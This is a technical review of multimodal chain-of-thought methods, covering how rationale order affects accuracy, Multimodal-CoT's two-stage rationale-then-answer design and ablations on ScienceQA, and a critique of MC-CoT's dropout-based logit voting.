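The results conflict. Compared with giving only the answer, writing a rationale after it raised UnifiedQA's accuracy by 4 points and lowered FLAN-Alpaca's by 12, although both are small T5-family models fine-tuned on the same dataset. Putting the rationale before the answer instead of after it made little difference to FLAN-Alpaca or LLaVA but lowered GPT-3's accuracy by at least 13 points.

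### Do the proposed explanations fit?

Lu and colleagues attribute GPT-3's poor results mainly to missing answers, because a model that writes a long lecture and explanation first may reach its token limit or stop early before it answers. Their figures make the token limit an unlikely cause. GPT-3 scored 60.6% when it wrote only a lecture before the answer and 56.0% when it wrote only an explanation, although explanations are less than half as long. Early stopping remains possible, but it would have had to be very common. The scoring method picks the option most similar to the output, so an output with no answer should be right at least as often as a random guess, or about 40% of the time. If so, about two-thirds of the outputs in the lowest-scoring case would have had to lack an answer to account for the whole drop.

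The evidence against missing answers as the explanation is stronger for FLAN-Alpaca. Zhang and colleagues found that its outputs always stayed under 400 tokens, well within the limit of 512. The answer-first version also did just as badly, even though stopping early cannot cut off an answer at the start of the output.

Missing answers are still a problem for models that write long traces, as Perek and colleagues' figures show. *PRISM-Bench* (2025), a visual-puzzle benchmark, also reports that models prompted to reason first sometimes reached the length limit before answering.

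Zhang and colleagues blame false rationales instead, and designed their two-stage system to produce better ones. The small model often misstates what a picture shows, then answers in line with the mistake. This is a good explanation for the 69.32% accuracy with the rationale first, but it can't explain the 69.68% with the answer first, because a false rationale written after the answer cannot affect it.

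A loss dominated by rationale tokens would lower the score whether the answer comes before or after the rationale, because the answer is the same small fraction of the target in both orders. FLAN-Alpaca's score fell by 12.3 and 12.0 points in the two orders. A small model might use most of its capacity to reproduce lectures and have little left for choosing the right option.

UnifiedQA is the main evidence against this explanation, because its targets had the same imbalance and its accuracy rose. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. UnifiedQA was already specialized for multiple-choice questions, and it received captions for the pictures, while FLAN-Alpaca had only the text. Much of the conflict between the results also comes from the direct-answering scores, which differ by 11.5 points, while the answer-first scores differ by only 4.4. So UnifiedQA may have gained partly because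 its direct-answering score was low to begin with.

The loss imbalance is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the 69.68% accuracy. A direct test would be to retrain FLAN-Alpaca with more weight on the answer tokens and check whether its accuracy returns to about 81%. SCALe comes closest to this test, but it used larger models that reason before answering, and it recovered at most 2.4 points on ScienceQA.

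### Why a rationale after the answer can help

Wadhwa and colleagues found that putting the answer before the reasoning gave higher accuracy than putting it after in all nine of their combinations, and both orders always beat direct answering. Student models trained with the answer first could stop after giving it without losing accuracy, so reasoning at answering time cannot account for their gain.

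They then shuffled the words of each training rationale. This lowered average accuracy from 69.9% to 32.7% when the rationale came before the answer, but only from 73.2% to 72.0% when it came after. In another experiment, they kept only the few words in each rationale that most influenced the answer, and the students did as well as with the full text. A rationale after the answer thus seems to work as an extra training signal that teaches the model which concepts connect the question to the answer, and it doesn't need to be an argument to do this. UnifiedQA's gain may have the same cause.

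This benefit depends on changing the weights. When a model is only prompted, a rationale that comes after the answer cannot influence the answer this way. Wadhwa and colleagues note that Wei and colleagues saw no improvement from that order in their prompting experiments.

Wadhwa and colleagues' comparison may understate the value of reasoning first. Their teacher model saw the right answer when it wrote the rationales, and one of the published rationales begins "The answer is B because". A student that learns to write such text must choose B before reasoning, even though the final answer line comes last. The order therefore depends on where the text first commits to an answer, which can be well before that line. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in text-only mathematics, letting the teacher see the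 answer lowered the student's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 16.2 points. Most of the harm came from rationales that stated the answer early instead of deriving it, and an instruction to derive the result first recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

### Order in larger vision-language models

The LLaVA result suggests that order matters less once a model is large enough and can see the picture. Reasoning first scored 1.15 points higher than answering first, a difference of about 49 of the 4,241 test questions. It reached 89.77% after 6 passes through the training data, while answering first took 12. The researchers concluded that reasoning first mainly speeds up training and adds little to the final accuracy.

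A more recent paper, *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on both orders. Each training example appeared with its rationale before the answer and with the same rationale after it, and the training loss was the sum of the losses on the two versions. Because each model learned both orders, the experiment compares the orders at inference, not in training.

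On the easier A-OKVQA questions, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 86.5% when it reasoned first and 88.0% when it answered first, while LLaVA scored 78.8% and 78.6%. There were only 70 hard questions, and the fine-tuned Qwen model got one more of them right when it reasoned first.

The researchers also used e-SNLI-VE, where the model decides whether a picture supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Before fine-tuning, Qwen was far better at recognizing contradictions when it reasoned first, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 79.2 against 52.1. Afterward it scored 87.4 reasoning first and 88.4 answering first. Both fine-tuned models did slightly better on all three labels when they answered first. Training had improved direct answers enough that writing an explanation first no longer helped.

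These tasks may require little reasoning. A-OKVQA's short rationales usually supply one missing fact, and few ScienceQA questions need more than one step of reasoning from the image. Grade-school word problems require intermediate results, and Magister and colleagues' T5 model clearly improved on them after learning to write out its solutions. *PRISM-Bench* includes a visual task that also takes several steps, finding the first mistake in a written solution to a puzzle. When prompted to reason first, Llama 3.2 11B Vision improved from 20.2% to 34.4% on this task, although the effect varied widely among the five models tested.

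## Multimodal-CoT: reasoning and answering as two separately trained steps

Multimodal-CoT consists of two models with the same design. The first takes the image and question and generates a rationale. The second takes the same inputs plus the rationale and generates the answer. Zhang and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Amazon Web Services, released the method in February 2023 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2024. They had found that a single small model was about 12 points less accurate when it generated a rationale before the answer. Using two models let them examine the rationale separately from the answer.

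The revised 2024 version uses a different language model and image encoder from the 2023 version, and most of its scores differ. The figures below are mainly from the 2024 version because it contains the fuller set of experiments.

### Two training runs and one chain

Let X stand for the image, question, context and options, R for the rationale and A for the answer. The procedure has three steps:

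1. Train a rationale model on X → R, with the gold rationale as the target.
2. Train an answering model on X, R → A. Its text input is the question, context and options with the gold rationale added at the end, and it also receives the image. Its target is the answer alone.
3. For a new question, let the rationale model write a rationale R̂. Add R̂ to the question and give both to the answering model, along with the image.

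In principle, the probability of an answer adds up over every rationale the model might write. Multimodal-CoT uses a single rationale instead:

R̂ = the rationale with the highest p(R | X)

Â = the answer with the highest p(A | R̂, X)

If R̂ is wrong, no other rationale can outvote it.

For the magnet question, the rationale model receives the picture, the question, the hint about attracting and repelling, and the two options. It writes that the two nearest poles are a north and a south, that unlike poles attract, and that the magnets will therefore attract. The answering model receives the same picture and text with this rationale appended, and outputs "The answer is (A)." Without image features, the rationale model incorrectly writes that two south poles face each other, which leads the answering model to output (B).

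The two models have the same design but separate weights. In the training commands of the official code repository, *mm cot*, both start from the same pretrained language model, so the answering model does not build on what the rationale model learned. Each model in the larger version has 738 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues describe their system as having under 1 billion parameters. That is true of each model, but the two together have about 1.5 billion, not counting the image encoder.

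Splitting the task also focuses the answering model's loss entirely on the choice of option, because its target contains only the answer. In a one-stage target, the answer is a small fraction of the tokens. In text-only experiments with the smaller model, Zhang and colleagues measured 69.32% accuracy for one-stage reasoning and 78.57% for the two-stage system. The 2023 version reported a smaller gain from the same change, from 67.86% to 70.53%. In both versions, the two-stage system without images still did worse than a model that answered directly.

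### The architecture

Both stages use FLAN-Alpaca, a version of the T5 language model that others had fine-tuned to follow instructions. A Vision Transformer (ViT) encodes the images and is not trained further.

Suppose the text has n tokens and the language model uses vectors of length d. The computation then runs as follows:

| Step | Computation | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the text | T = Encoder(text) | n × d |
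| Encode the image | P = ViT(image) | 145 × 1,024 |
| Project the image vectors | V = P W₀ | 145 × d |
| Match text to image patches | C = softmax(T Vᵀ / √d) V | n × d |
| Compute the gate | λ = sigmoid(W₁T + W₂C) | n × d |
| Fuse text and image | F = (1 − λ) · T + λ · C | n × d |

The attention step has a single head, so each text token has one set of 145 weights, which add up to 1. The gate has a separate λ for each entry in the vector. If an entry is 0.8 in the text vector and −0.4 in the image vector, and its λ is 0.25, the fused entry is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5.

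The decoder reads F and writes the rationale in the first stage and the answer in the second.

For questions without a picture, Zhang and colleagues use all-zero image vectors to signal that the model should ignore the image. These zeros alone do not leave the text vectors unchanged. If V is zero, so is C, and the fused result is (1 − λ) · T, with λ = sigmoid(W₁T). The text vectors shrink unless the gate closes (λ near 0), so the model has to learn either to close the gate or to work with smaller vectors.

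In the second stage, the text includes the rationale, and each word of the rationale has its own row in T, so the model draws image information separately for "north" and "south". The answering model therefore has the information needed to detect a rationale that contradicts the image, but its training does little to encourage this because the gold rationales it learns from agree with their images.

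### Why the rationales were wrong

The text-only version of the two-stage system generated rationales that scored 90.73 on ROUGE-L, but it answered only 78.57% of the questions correctly, compared with 81.63% for direct answering. Zhang and colleagues read 50 of its wrong answers, chosen at random, and found that 28 of the rationales (56%) contained an invented visual fact, such as the two south poles.

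The training data made such inventions likely. The gold rationale for the magnets names the two nearest poles, and SFT raises the probability of that sentence even when the model can't see the picture. A text-only model can lower its loss by learning how often each combination of poles occurs and stating a likely one as fact. It has no training examples where the correct output is that the poles are unknown.

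Zhang and colleagues first tried to supply the missing information with captions, added to the text in both stages. Accuracy rose only from 78.57% to 79.37%. When a caption mentions two magnets but not their poles, the model still has to guess. With ViT features instead, accuracy rose to 85.31%, and the new system answered correctly in 17 of the 28 cases with invented facts (60.7%). Most of the other 11 involved maps.

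With only 50 errors in the sample, the true share of invented facts could be more than ten percentage points above or below 56%. The sample still seems roughly representative, because the 17 corrected cases make up 34% of its errors, and the error rate over the full test set fell by a similar 31%, from 21.43% to 14.69%.

### The rationale and the image depend on each other

For the smaller model, Zhang and colleagues report accuracy with and without each of the two additions:

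| | Without image features | With image features | Gain from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 81.63% | 82.62% | +0.99 |
| Two-stage, with a rationale | 78.57% | 85.31% | +6.74 |
| Gain from the rationale | −3.06 | +2.69 | |

Without the image, writing a rationale lowers accuracy by about 3 points, or about 130 of the 4,241 test questions. With the image, it raises accuracy by nearly 3 points, or about 114 questions. The image makes little difference when the model answers directly. Most of its benefit appears only when the model also describes the image in a rationale and reasons from that description.

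One reason may be that the rationale trains the model to read pictures. In direct answering, the only feedback on the magnet item is whether (A) was right, and the model can get that right by favoring one option. The rationale model must produce "north" and "south" in the right places, which it can do reliably only if it extracts the poles from the image vectors. The rationale would then serve partly as a label for the picture. This would explain why image features alone add only one point, though Zhang and colleagues did not test the explanation separately.

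The advantage is larger in the 738-million-parameter model, which scored 84.56% without the two-stage framework and 90.45% with it, a gain of 5.89 points. Without image features, its two-stage accuracy was 83.97%, below the smaller model's 85.31% with them, so the extra parameters made up for only some of the missing visual information.

Zhang and colleagues added captions to the final system's input, according to their implementation details and the commands in *mm cot*. Some of the 6.74 points may therefore come from captions, although the caption experiment suggests less than one point. The captions come from InstructBLIP, a much larger VLM, so the later system is not fully independent of large models either.

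The other, more serious gap is that these ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) compare the two-stage system only with direct answering. Zhang and colleagues give no result for a one-stage model that receives image features and reasons before answering. Such a model might have gained as much, since the 2.69 points could come from having a rationale that draws on the image. Their text-only results favor the split, but LLaVA, with 13 billion parameters, reached 90.92% while writing the rationale and answer in one pass, so a sufficiently large model evidently does not need two stages.

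Accuracy during training shows a similar pattern. Both two-stage systems were more accurate early on than the model that answered directly. The version without image features lost its lead as training continued, while the version with them kept improving.

### What kind of image features help

Zhang and colleagues also trained the smaller system with other image encoders:

| Image encoder | Vectors per image | Accuracy |
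|---|---|---|
| ViT | 145 | 85.31% |
| CLIP | 49 | 84.27% |
| DETR, an object detector | 100 | 83.16% |
| ResNet-50, averaged over the image | 1, repeated | 82.86% |

The ResNet result is the most informative. This version averages the whole picture into one vector and repeats it to match the length of the text. Because the repeated vectors are identical, their weighted average is the same whatever the weights, so the attention step gives every word the same visual information. The system therefore can't process one magnet's left end and the other's right end separately. Its accuracy is only 0.24 points above that of direct answering with ViT. The encoders also differ in architecture and training, so the loss of location is not the only possible cause.

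How the model combines text and image mattered less. An alternative design borrowed from the VLM BLIP gives every block of the text encoder its own attention to the image, instead of fusing text and image once at the end. It scored 84.60%, slightly below the simpler design. Replacing FLAN-Alpaca with other language models of similar size gave 83.19% for FLAN-T5 and 82.55% for UnifiedQA. These differences are as large as the gain from the rationale.

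### Results on ScienceQA

The scores below come from Zhang and colleagues' comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received two worked examples in the prompt but not the image itself. The other models were trained on ScienceQA.

| | Parameters | All questions | Questions with an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 173 billion | 75.17% | 67.43% |
| GPT-4 | not disclosed | 83.99% | 71.49% |
| Multimodal-CoT, base | 223 million | 85.31% | 82.75% |
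| Human participants | – | 88.40% | 87.50% |
| Multimodal-CoT, large | 738 million | 90.45% | 88.25% |
| LLaVA | 13 billion | 90.92% | 88.00% |
| InstructBLIP | 11 billion | – | 90.70% |

Multimodal-CoT outperformed GPT-3.5 by 15 points, which was remarkable for such a small model in early 2023, but the comparison is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems. Multimodal-CoT was trained on more than 12,000 questions from the same collection, and probably more than half of the test questions repeat the wording of a training question. The GPT models were given only two examples. The human participants had no comparable training on the dataset either, so the model's higher score doesn't mean it was better at science.

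By 2024, newer open models had exceeded these scores, and the larger Multimodal-CoT model answered fewer than half of M3CoT's questions correctly. The experiments are still useful because they compare rationales with and without visual information.

### Results on other datasets

On A-OKVQA's multiple-choice questions, the smaller model scored 50.57%, compared with 47.86% for a baseline without images and 25% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues used the validation set because the test answers are hidden. That set has roughly 1,000 questions, so chance alone could produce the 2.7-point difference between the model and the baseline.

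The Multimodal-CoT paper's A-OKVQA comparison also omits some strong models. Tan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting the Power of Small Multimodal Reasoning Models to Match Larger Models*, list GPV-2, with 300 million parameters, at 60.3% and the much larger BLIP-2 at 70.2%. A-OKVQA's rationales usually supply a missing fact, so learning to write them may not help a small model that does not know the fact.

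Zhang and colleagues then tested their larger ScienceQA model, without further training, on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems in many subjects. It scored 28.7%. They call this effective generalization because it matched or exceeded several models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Those models scored between 26.8% and 28.7%, and guessing would score about 25% because most MMMU questions have four options. GPT-4V scored 56.8% and Gemini Ultra 59.4%. Multimodal-CoT did only slightly better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence that its reasoning carried over.

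More recently, *Cross Domain Evaluation of Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of different datasets* (Tiwari, Maheshwari and Agarwal, 2025) adapted the Multimodal-CoT code to A-OKVQA, OK-VQA (open-ended questions about photographs that require outside knowledge) and ChartQA (questions about charts). It reports that image features reduced invented facts in the rationales, but that the benefit of reasoning varied widely by question type, and that commonsense questions were especially difficult.

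This result gives some reason to doubt that the two-stage method generalizes, but it is not a strong test of the method. For ChartQA, Tiwari and colleagues used fixed rules to generate about 20,000 questions from the data tables behind the charts. These questions had no written solutions, and the code filled their rationale fields with empty text, so the first stage had no reasoning to imitate. They also trained for only one pass through the data, on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics card, so low accuracy on ChartQA could have causes other than the method.

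### The errors that remained

Zhang and colleagues examined 50 incorrect answers from the finished system. They classified 80% as commonsense mistakes and 14% as logical mistakes. In the other 6%, the rationale was correct or empty.

The "commonsense" label covers several kinds of error. In one example, the model names San Francisco instead of Las Vegas as the city marked on a map. In another, it miscounts the particles on each side of a membrane. Both questions depend on reading the picture correctly, although the map question also requires some geography. A third example involves no visual difficulty: the model wrongly places "hardship" between the dictionary guide words "helping" and "hunter". Zhang and colleagues do not say how many of the 40 commonsense errors were visual, so we can't tell from their breakdown how much of the original problem remained after they added image features.

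The logical mistakes are easier to identify because the contradiction is in the text, and they would remain even if the model read every picture perfectly. One question describes a horse with two copies of the gene variant for a reddish-brown coat. The model first writes that the coat must be reddish-brown, then repeats the correct rules of inheritance, but gives black as the final color. In another question, one car covers 445 miles and a second covers 170 miles in the same ten hours, and the task is to pick the slower car. The model copies both distances correctly but picks the faster one.

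The last category contains only three cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rationale may not have influenced the answer in them, but the problem in their published example is that the rationale, though accurate, gives no grounds for any of the options. The answering model therefore had to choose without help. The question is which trait of an extinct snake a fossil reveals. The gold rationale consists of general remarks about fossils and never mentions the snake's long, thin body, which is the correct answer. The model reproduces these remarks and chooses "large fins on its body".

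The sample also contains only wrong answers. It cannot show how often the system answered correctly after a false rationale.

### Why the published figures differ

Papers that compare themselves with Multimodal-CoT do not always use the same scores for it. The larger model's accuracy is 91.68% in the 2023 version and 90.45% in the 2024 one. Tan and colleagues use the older figure, along with 84.91% for the smaller model. The two versions of the paper describe different systems:

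| Smaller model | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | UnifiedQA | FLAN-Alpaca |
| Image encoder | DETR | ViT |
| Target rationale | Lecture and explanation | Explanation |
| Direct answering, text only | 80.40% | 81.63% |
| Two-stage, text only | 70.53% | 78.57% |
| Two-stage, with captions | 71.12% | 79.37% |
| Two-stage, with image features | 84.91% | 85.31% |
| ROUGE-L, with image features | 96.97 | 93.46 |
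| Share of sampled errors with invented facts | 64% | 56% |
| Share of those that image features corrected | 62.5% | 60.7% |

The examples show the change in the target. The 2023 rationale for the magnets begins with a long passage on what poles are, while the 2024 one begins with the instruction to find the nearest poles. In the code, an older copy of the instructions from Amazon Science uses UnifiedQA, DETR and a setting for lecture plus explanation, while the current repository uses FLAN-Alpaca, ViT and the explanation alone. Dropping the lecture probably also explains the lower ROUGE-L score, because stock lectures inflate that measure.

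In both versions, the main finding is that writing a rationale without the image lowers accuracy below that of direct answering, and that adding image features more than reverses the loss. But the loss fell from 9.87 points in the 2023 version to 3.06 in the 2024 version.

The similar totals also hide large changes by subject. Tan and colleagues reproduce the older breakdown, which can be set against the newer one:

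| | Base, 2023 | Base, 2024 | Large, 2023 | Large, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 87.52% | 84.06% | 95.91% | 91.03% |
| Social science | 77.17% | 92.35% | 82.00% | 93.70% |
| Language | 85.82% | 82.18% | 90.82% | 86.64% |
| Questions with an image | 82.90% | 82.75% | 88.80% | 88.25% |
| All questions | 84.91% | 85.31% | 91.68% | 90.45% |

Social science scores rose by 15 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one, while scores in the other two subjects fell. A later method that beats the 2023 system mainly in social science may therefore have no advantage over the 2024 system in that subject.

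The new language model cannot explain the whole change, because UnifiedQA, the language model used in 2023, scored 82.55% in the 2024 set-up, 2.36 points lower than in 2023. The new image encoder is an unlikely cause of this drop, since ViT scored 2.15 points higher than DETR in Zhang and colleagues' direct comparison. Removing the lectures is a plausible cause, because the rationale model is no longer trained to write out the general rule before applying it, and the answering model no longer receives the rule as input. Differences in training could also be responsible. The 2024 paper mentions up to 20 passes through the data, while the repository's command for the larger model specifies 50.

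### Training on gold rationales, testing on generated ones

The answering model learns from gold rationales but then has to use generated ones. The commands in *mm cot* match the paper's procedure, supplying generated rationales for the validation and test questions but not for the training questions. The training rationales therefore all fit the picture and, in most cases, lead to the right answer.

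The consequences depend on how closely it learns to follow them. Let q be the share of test questions for which the generated rationale supports the right option. Let a be the answering model's accuracy on those questions and b its accuracy on the rest. Then:

accuracy = q · a + (1 − q) · b

Training on gold rationales pushes a toward 1 but gives the second model almost no practice on the cases that determine b. The easiest strategy is to pick the option that matches the rationale's last sentence. A second model that does this only converts the rationale's conclusion into an option letter, so a is close to 1, b is close to 0, and accuracy is about q.

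Suppose q is 0.80. A model that copies every conclusion scores 80%. If it could detect false rationales and answer those questions directly with 40% accuracy, it would score 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 88%.

The text-only results suggest that the real system behaved more like the copying model. The answering model received the same question, context and options as the direct-answering model, which reached 81.63% accuracy. It could have matched that score by ignoring the rationale, but it scored 78.57%. It therefore relied too heavily on the rationales, and training on gold ones is a likely reason.

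Tan and colleagues compared the Multimodal-CoT framework's answers when it was given no rationale, a generated rationale or the gold rationale. Generated rationales brought only a limited improvement over none, while gold ones raised accuracy significantly. They attribute the gap to the poor quality of the generated rationales, which their own method, MC-CoT, is designed to improve by voting during training. The gap may also arise because gold rationales often reveal the answer and are the kind of text the answering model trained on. The comparison does not separate these effects from the value of better reasoning.

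One-stage models have a similar problem, exposure bias, but the two-stage design makes it easier to address because the rationale is an ordinary input that developers can replace. Zhang and colleagues suggest filtering out irrelevant rationales before the second stage. Developers could also train the answering model on generated rationales, but these should not come from a rationale model trained on the same questions, because it would make fewer mistakes on them than on new ones. They could instead divide the training set into five parts and train five rationale models, each on four parts, to write the rationales for the remaining part. The answering model would then train on realistic errors and could learn when to rely on the picture over the text. Training five extra rationale models is practical at 223 million parameters. Because ScienceQA repeats questions, the generated rationales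 would still look better than they would on new material, unless similar questions were kept in the same part.

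## Voting among several rationales during training

Multimodal-CoT writes a single rationale for each question, so misreading the picture usually leads to a wrong answer. MC-CoT (Multimodal Consistent Chain-of-Thought) tries to make that rationale more reliable by combining several predictions during training. Tan and colleagues released it in November 2023, and the ECCV computer vision conference accepted it in 2024. MC-CoT keeps the two separately trained steps of Multimodal-CoT, and after training it still writes one rationale and one answer.

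Tan and colleagues call their method "self-consistency training", after an older technique that works differently. The word "consistency" has at least three meanings in this literature:

| Meaning | What has to agree | When |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | The final answers of several sampled chains of reasoning | At answering time |
| MC-CoT's voting | Several predictions by the same network for the same input | During training |
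| Process–answer consistency | The answer and the evidence it should follow from | Within one response |

*Seeing is not Enough* (2026) defines process–answer consistency as Â = P(e(I), Q, d), where Â is the model's answer, e(I) is the evidence the model extracts from image I, and P is the correct procedure for question Q and decision d. A failure is perceptual if the evidence lacks the relevant fact, and a process failure if the evidence contains that fact but the answer does not follow from it.

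A model can be consistent in all three ways and still be wrong. If it always reads the north pole of one magnet as a south pole, every sampled chain concludes that the magnets repel, every training pass favors the same option, and the answer follows from the misread evidence.

### Self-consistency at answering time

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single most likely chain of reasoning with a vote among many. The model samples many chains for one question, and a program extracts the final answer from each and selects the most frequent one. The chains can differ completely because the vote uses only their final answers. The vote estimates which answer has the highest total probability over all the rationales the model might write.

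The method assumes that correct chains agree on their answer more often than incorrect ones do, since there are many ways to go wrong. This assumption held well for text-only arithmetic. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, while that of the 20-billion-parameter UL2 rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a task of joining the last letters of four words, UL2 scored 0% with and without voting, because a vote can't pick an answer that the model never gives.

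Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the chain, adjusted for length. PaLM then scored 74.1% on GSM8K, about the same as with equal votes. The weighting didn't help because the model assigned almost the same probability to correct and incorrect chains.

### How MC-CoT combines its predictions

MC-CoT generates varied rationales by using *dropout*, which sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero during training, so two passes over the same image and question give somewhat different outputs. Developers normally use dropout to keep a network from relying too heavily on any one internal value, and turn it off after training.

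Training has the following steps:

1. Run the rationale model several times on the same image and question, with different dropout each time.
2. At each position in the rationale, combine the scores that the passes give to every possible token. These scores are called *logits*, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.
3. Compute the loss by comparing the combined scores with the gold token.
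4. Do the same for the answering model, which reads the image, the question and a rationale.

Tan and colleagues describe the second step as a vote that selects the most common word at each position. Taken literally, this would not work well on freely written rationales. If one began "The nearest poles" and another "Unlike poles attract", the vote on the third word would be between "poles" and "attract". Selecting the most common word would also block training, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the selected word the same and so gives no direction for improvement.

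The pseudocode in their appendix averages logits instead of voting on words. This avoids both problems as long as all passes predict the next token after the same gold prefix, as they would in standard SFT. The passes then produce slightly different predictions for the next token of one rationale rather than different lines of reasoning, so they provide far less variety than self-consistency gets from sampling whole chains.

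The combination has two parts. For N passes with logits L¹ to Lᴺ, the first is the plain mean:

L̄ = (1/N) · Σᵢ Lⁱ

The second is a weighted mean that should give more influence to stable scores. For each token or option, σ is the standard deviation of its logit across the passes, and its weight is

w = 1/(1 + σ)

If a score never changes, its weight is 1, and if it has a standard deviation of 1, its weight is 0.5. The paper gives the weighted mean as

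L̂ = (1/N) · Σᵢ w Lⁱ / Σⱼ wⱼ

The final logits are an equal mixture of the two:

L* = α L̄ + (1 − α) L̂, with α = 0.5

### An example with two options

Suppose there are two options, the first is correct, and the model makes three passes:

| Pass | Logit of option 1 | Logit of option 2 | Probability of option 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 26.9% | 1.313 |
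| 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 71.1% | 0.341 |

The average of the three losses is 0.656. Averaging the logits first gives 1.433 and 1.133, so option 1 has a probability of 57.4% and the loss is 0.554.

The two procedures also train the model differently. With separate losses, the second pass gets most of the correction because it is wrong. The upward push on option 1's logit is 0.090 for the first pass, 0.244 for the second and 0.096 for the third. When the logits are averaged first, each pass gets the same push of 0.142. The totals are almost equal, at 0.430 and 0.426, so in this example averaging first mainly spreads the correction more evenly across the passes.

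### The weighted mean does not do what it should

A weighted mean over passes needs a weight for each pass, but MC-CoT's weight w has one value per option, shared by all passes. If the formula divided by the sum of the weights over passes, w would cancel out, leaving the plain mean divided by N. The printed formula appears to divide by the sum over options instead, which shrinks the logit of any option whose score varies across passes but does not favor the more reliable passes.

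In the example, option 1 has a standard deviation of 0.814 and a weight of 0.551, while option 2 has a standard deviation of 0.321 and a weight of 0.757. The printed formula gives weighted logits of 0.604 and 0.656, so the wrong option scores higher even though two of the three passes chose the right one.

The pseudocode differs from the formula again, because it leaves out the division by N. These are the results for the example:

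| Method | Final logits | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the separate losses | – | 0.656 |
| Plain mean of the logits | 1.433 and 1.133 | 0.554 |
| Mixture, printed formula | 1.019 and 0.895 | 0.633 |
| Mixture, pseudocode | 1.623 and 1.550 | 0.658 |

A deeper problem with shrinking logits is that the loss can change even when the predictions don't. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so subtracting 3 from every logit in the example leaves each pass's predictions unchanged. But it makes the logits negative, and shrinking a negative number toward zero raises it. The printed mixture then gives a loss of 0.529 instead of 0.633.

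The formula also can't be exactly what Tan and colleagues ran. When the model generates text, the weights would be summed over a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and dividing by that sum, which would be in the thousands, would shrink the weighted logits to nearly zero. A model trained on those logits alone could hardly learn, yet the version that uses only the weighted mean reached 89.79% on ScienceQA. If the pseudocode receives a batch of questions, it divides by the sum of weights over the whole batch, so the scaling for each question depends on the others in the batch.

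### What Jensen's inequality proves

Tan and colleagues support their method with Jensen's inequality. Cross-entropy, the loss used here, is a convex function of the logits, so the loss of the averaged logits is never higher than the average of the individual losses. This is why the loss of the averaged logits, 0.554, is below the average loss, 0.656.

The inequality is correct, but it holds for any set of logits, including those of an untrained model. It compares two ways of scoring the same passes on the same training example, not two trained models, and it doesn't measure performance on questions outside the training data. A lower loss is also not an advantage in itself when the loss scale has changed.

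The inequality also does not cover the full method, because L* is not a plain average. In the small pseudocode example, the loss of 0.658 is slightly above the average of the separate losses, so the guarantee fails.

The paper's second argument is that the plain mean has low bias, the weighted mean has low variance, and mixing them balances bias and variance. But this argument uses a formula for squared error, and the model trains on cross-entropy. The shared weights also do not favor consistent passes. MC-CoT can therefore be justified only by its results.

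### Results on ScienceQA and A-OKVQA

On ScienceQA, Tan and colleagues compare MC-CoT with the 2023 version of Multimodal-CoT. Both use UnifiedQA in the same two sizes.

| | Multimodal-CoT, base | MC-CoT, base | Multimodal-CoT, large | MC-CoT, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 87.52% | 91.87% | 95.91% | 95.47% |
| Social science | 77.17% | 84.59% | 82.00% | 89.99% |
| Language | 85.82% | 93.00% | 90.82% | 91.82% |
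| Questions with an image | 82.90% | 88.30% | 88.80% | 92.66% |
| Questions with no image or text context | 86.83% | 92.75% | 92.89% | 93.24% |
| All questions | 84.91% | 90.64% | 91.68% | 93.37% |

The base model answered about 243 more of the 4,241 test questions correctly, a gain far too large to be explained by which questions happened to be in the test. The model gained slightly more on questions with no image or text context than on questions with an image, so better reading of pictures cannot fully explain the improvement.

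The large model's gain of 1.69 points comes almost entirely from social science. The 2024 version of Multimodal-CoT scores 93.70% in that subject without voting, higher than MC-CoT's 89.99%, but its overall score of 90.45% is lower than MC-CoT's.

With FLAN-T5 as the language model, MC-CoT reached 90.73% at the base size and 94.88% at the large size. The large model beat the best LLaVA result in the comparison, 92.53%, which came from combining LLaVA with GPT-4. It is unclear how much of the last 1.5 points comes from the better language model, because there is no FLAN-T5 model trained the same way without voting to compare against.

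The largest gain was on A-OKVQA's multiple-choice questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 71.0%, slightly above that of the much larger BLIP-2. This is surprising because averaging dropout passes does not give a small model the outside knowledge these questions require.

Even stranger, MC-CoT scored 68.7% on open-ended A-OKVQA questions, only 2.3 points below its multiple-choice score. Apart from Multimodal-CoT, Tan and colleagues list both scores for six other fine-tuned models, with gaps of between 12 and 24 points. One possible explanation is that MC-CoT's input included the options in both tests. Neither figure should be treated as evidence about reasoning until this is ruled out.

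### Which part of the method matters

Tan and colleagues removed parts of the base model's training one at a time and tested the results on ScienceQA:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full MC-CoT | 90.64% |
| No voting on answers | 90.19% |
| Plain mean only | 90.03% |
| Weighted mean only | 89.79% |
| No voting on rationales | 84.70% |
| Voting only at answering time | 84.58% |

Without rationale voting, the gain disappears and accuracy is slightly below Multimodal-CoT's 84.91%. The first four versions differ by at most 36 questions, and Tan and colleagues don't report the number of passes or the variation between repeated training runs. The data therefore give little reason to prefer the mixture to the plain mean, or to vote on answers at all.

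The last row is not a fair test of self-consistency. If the model combined dropout passes at answering time the same way as in training, it averaged slightly different versions of one prediction, and turning dropout off already approximates that average. For self-consistency, Wang and colleagues instead sampled whole chains that could reach different conclusions.

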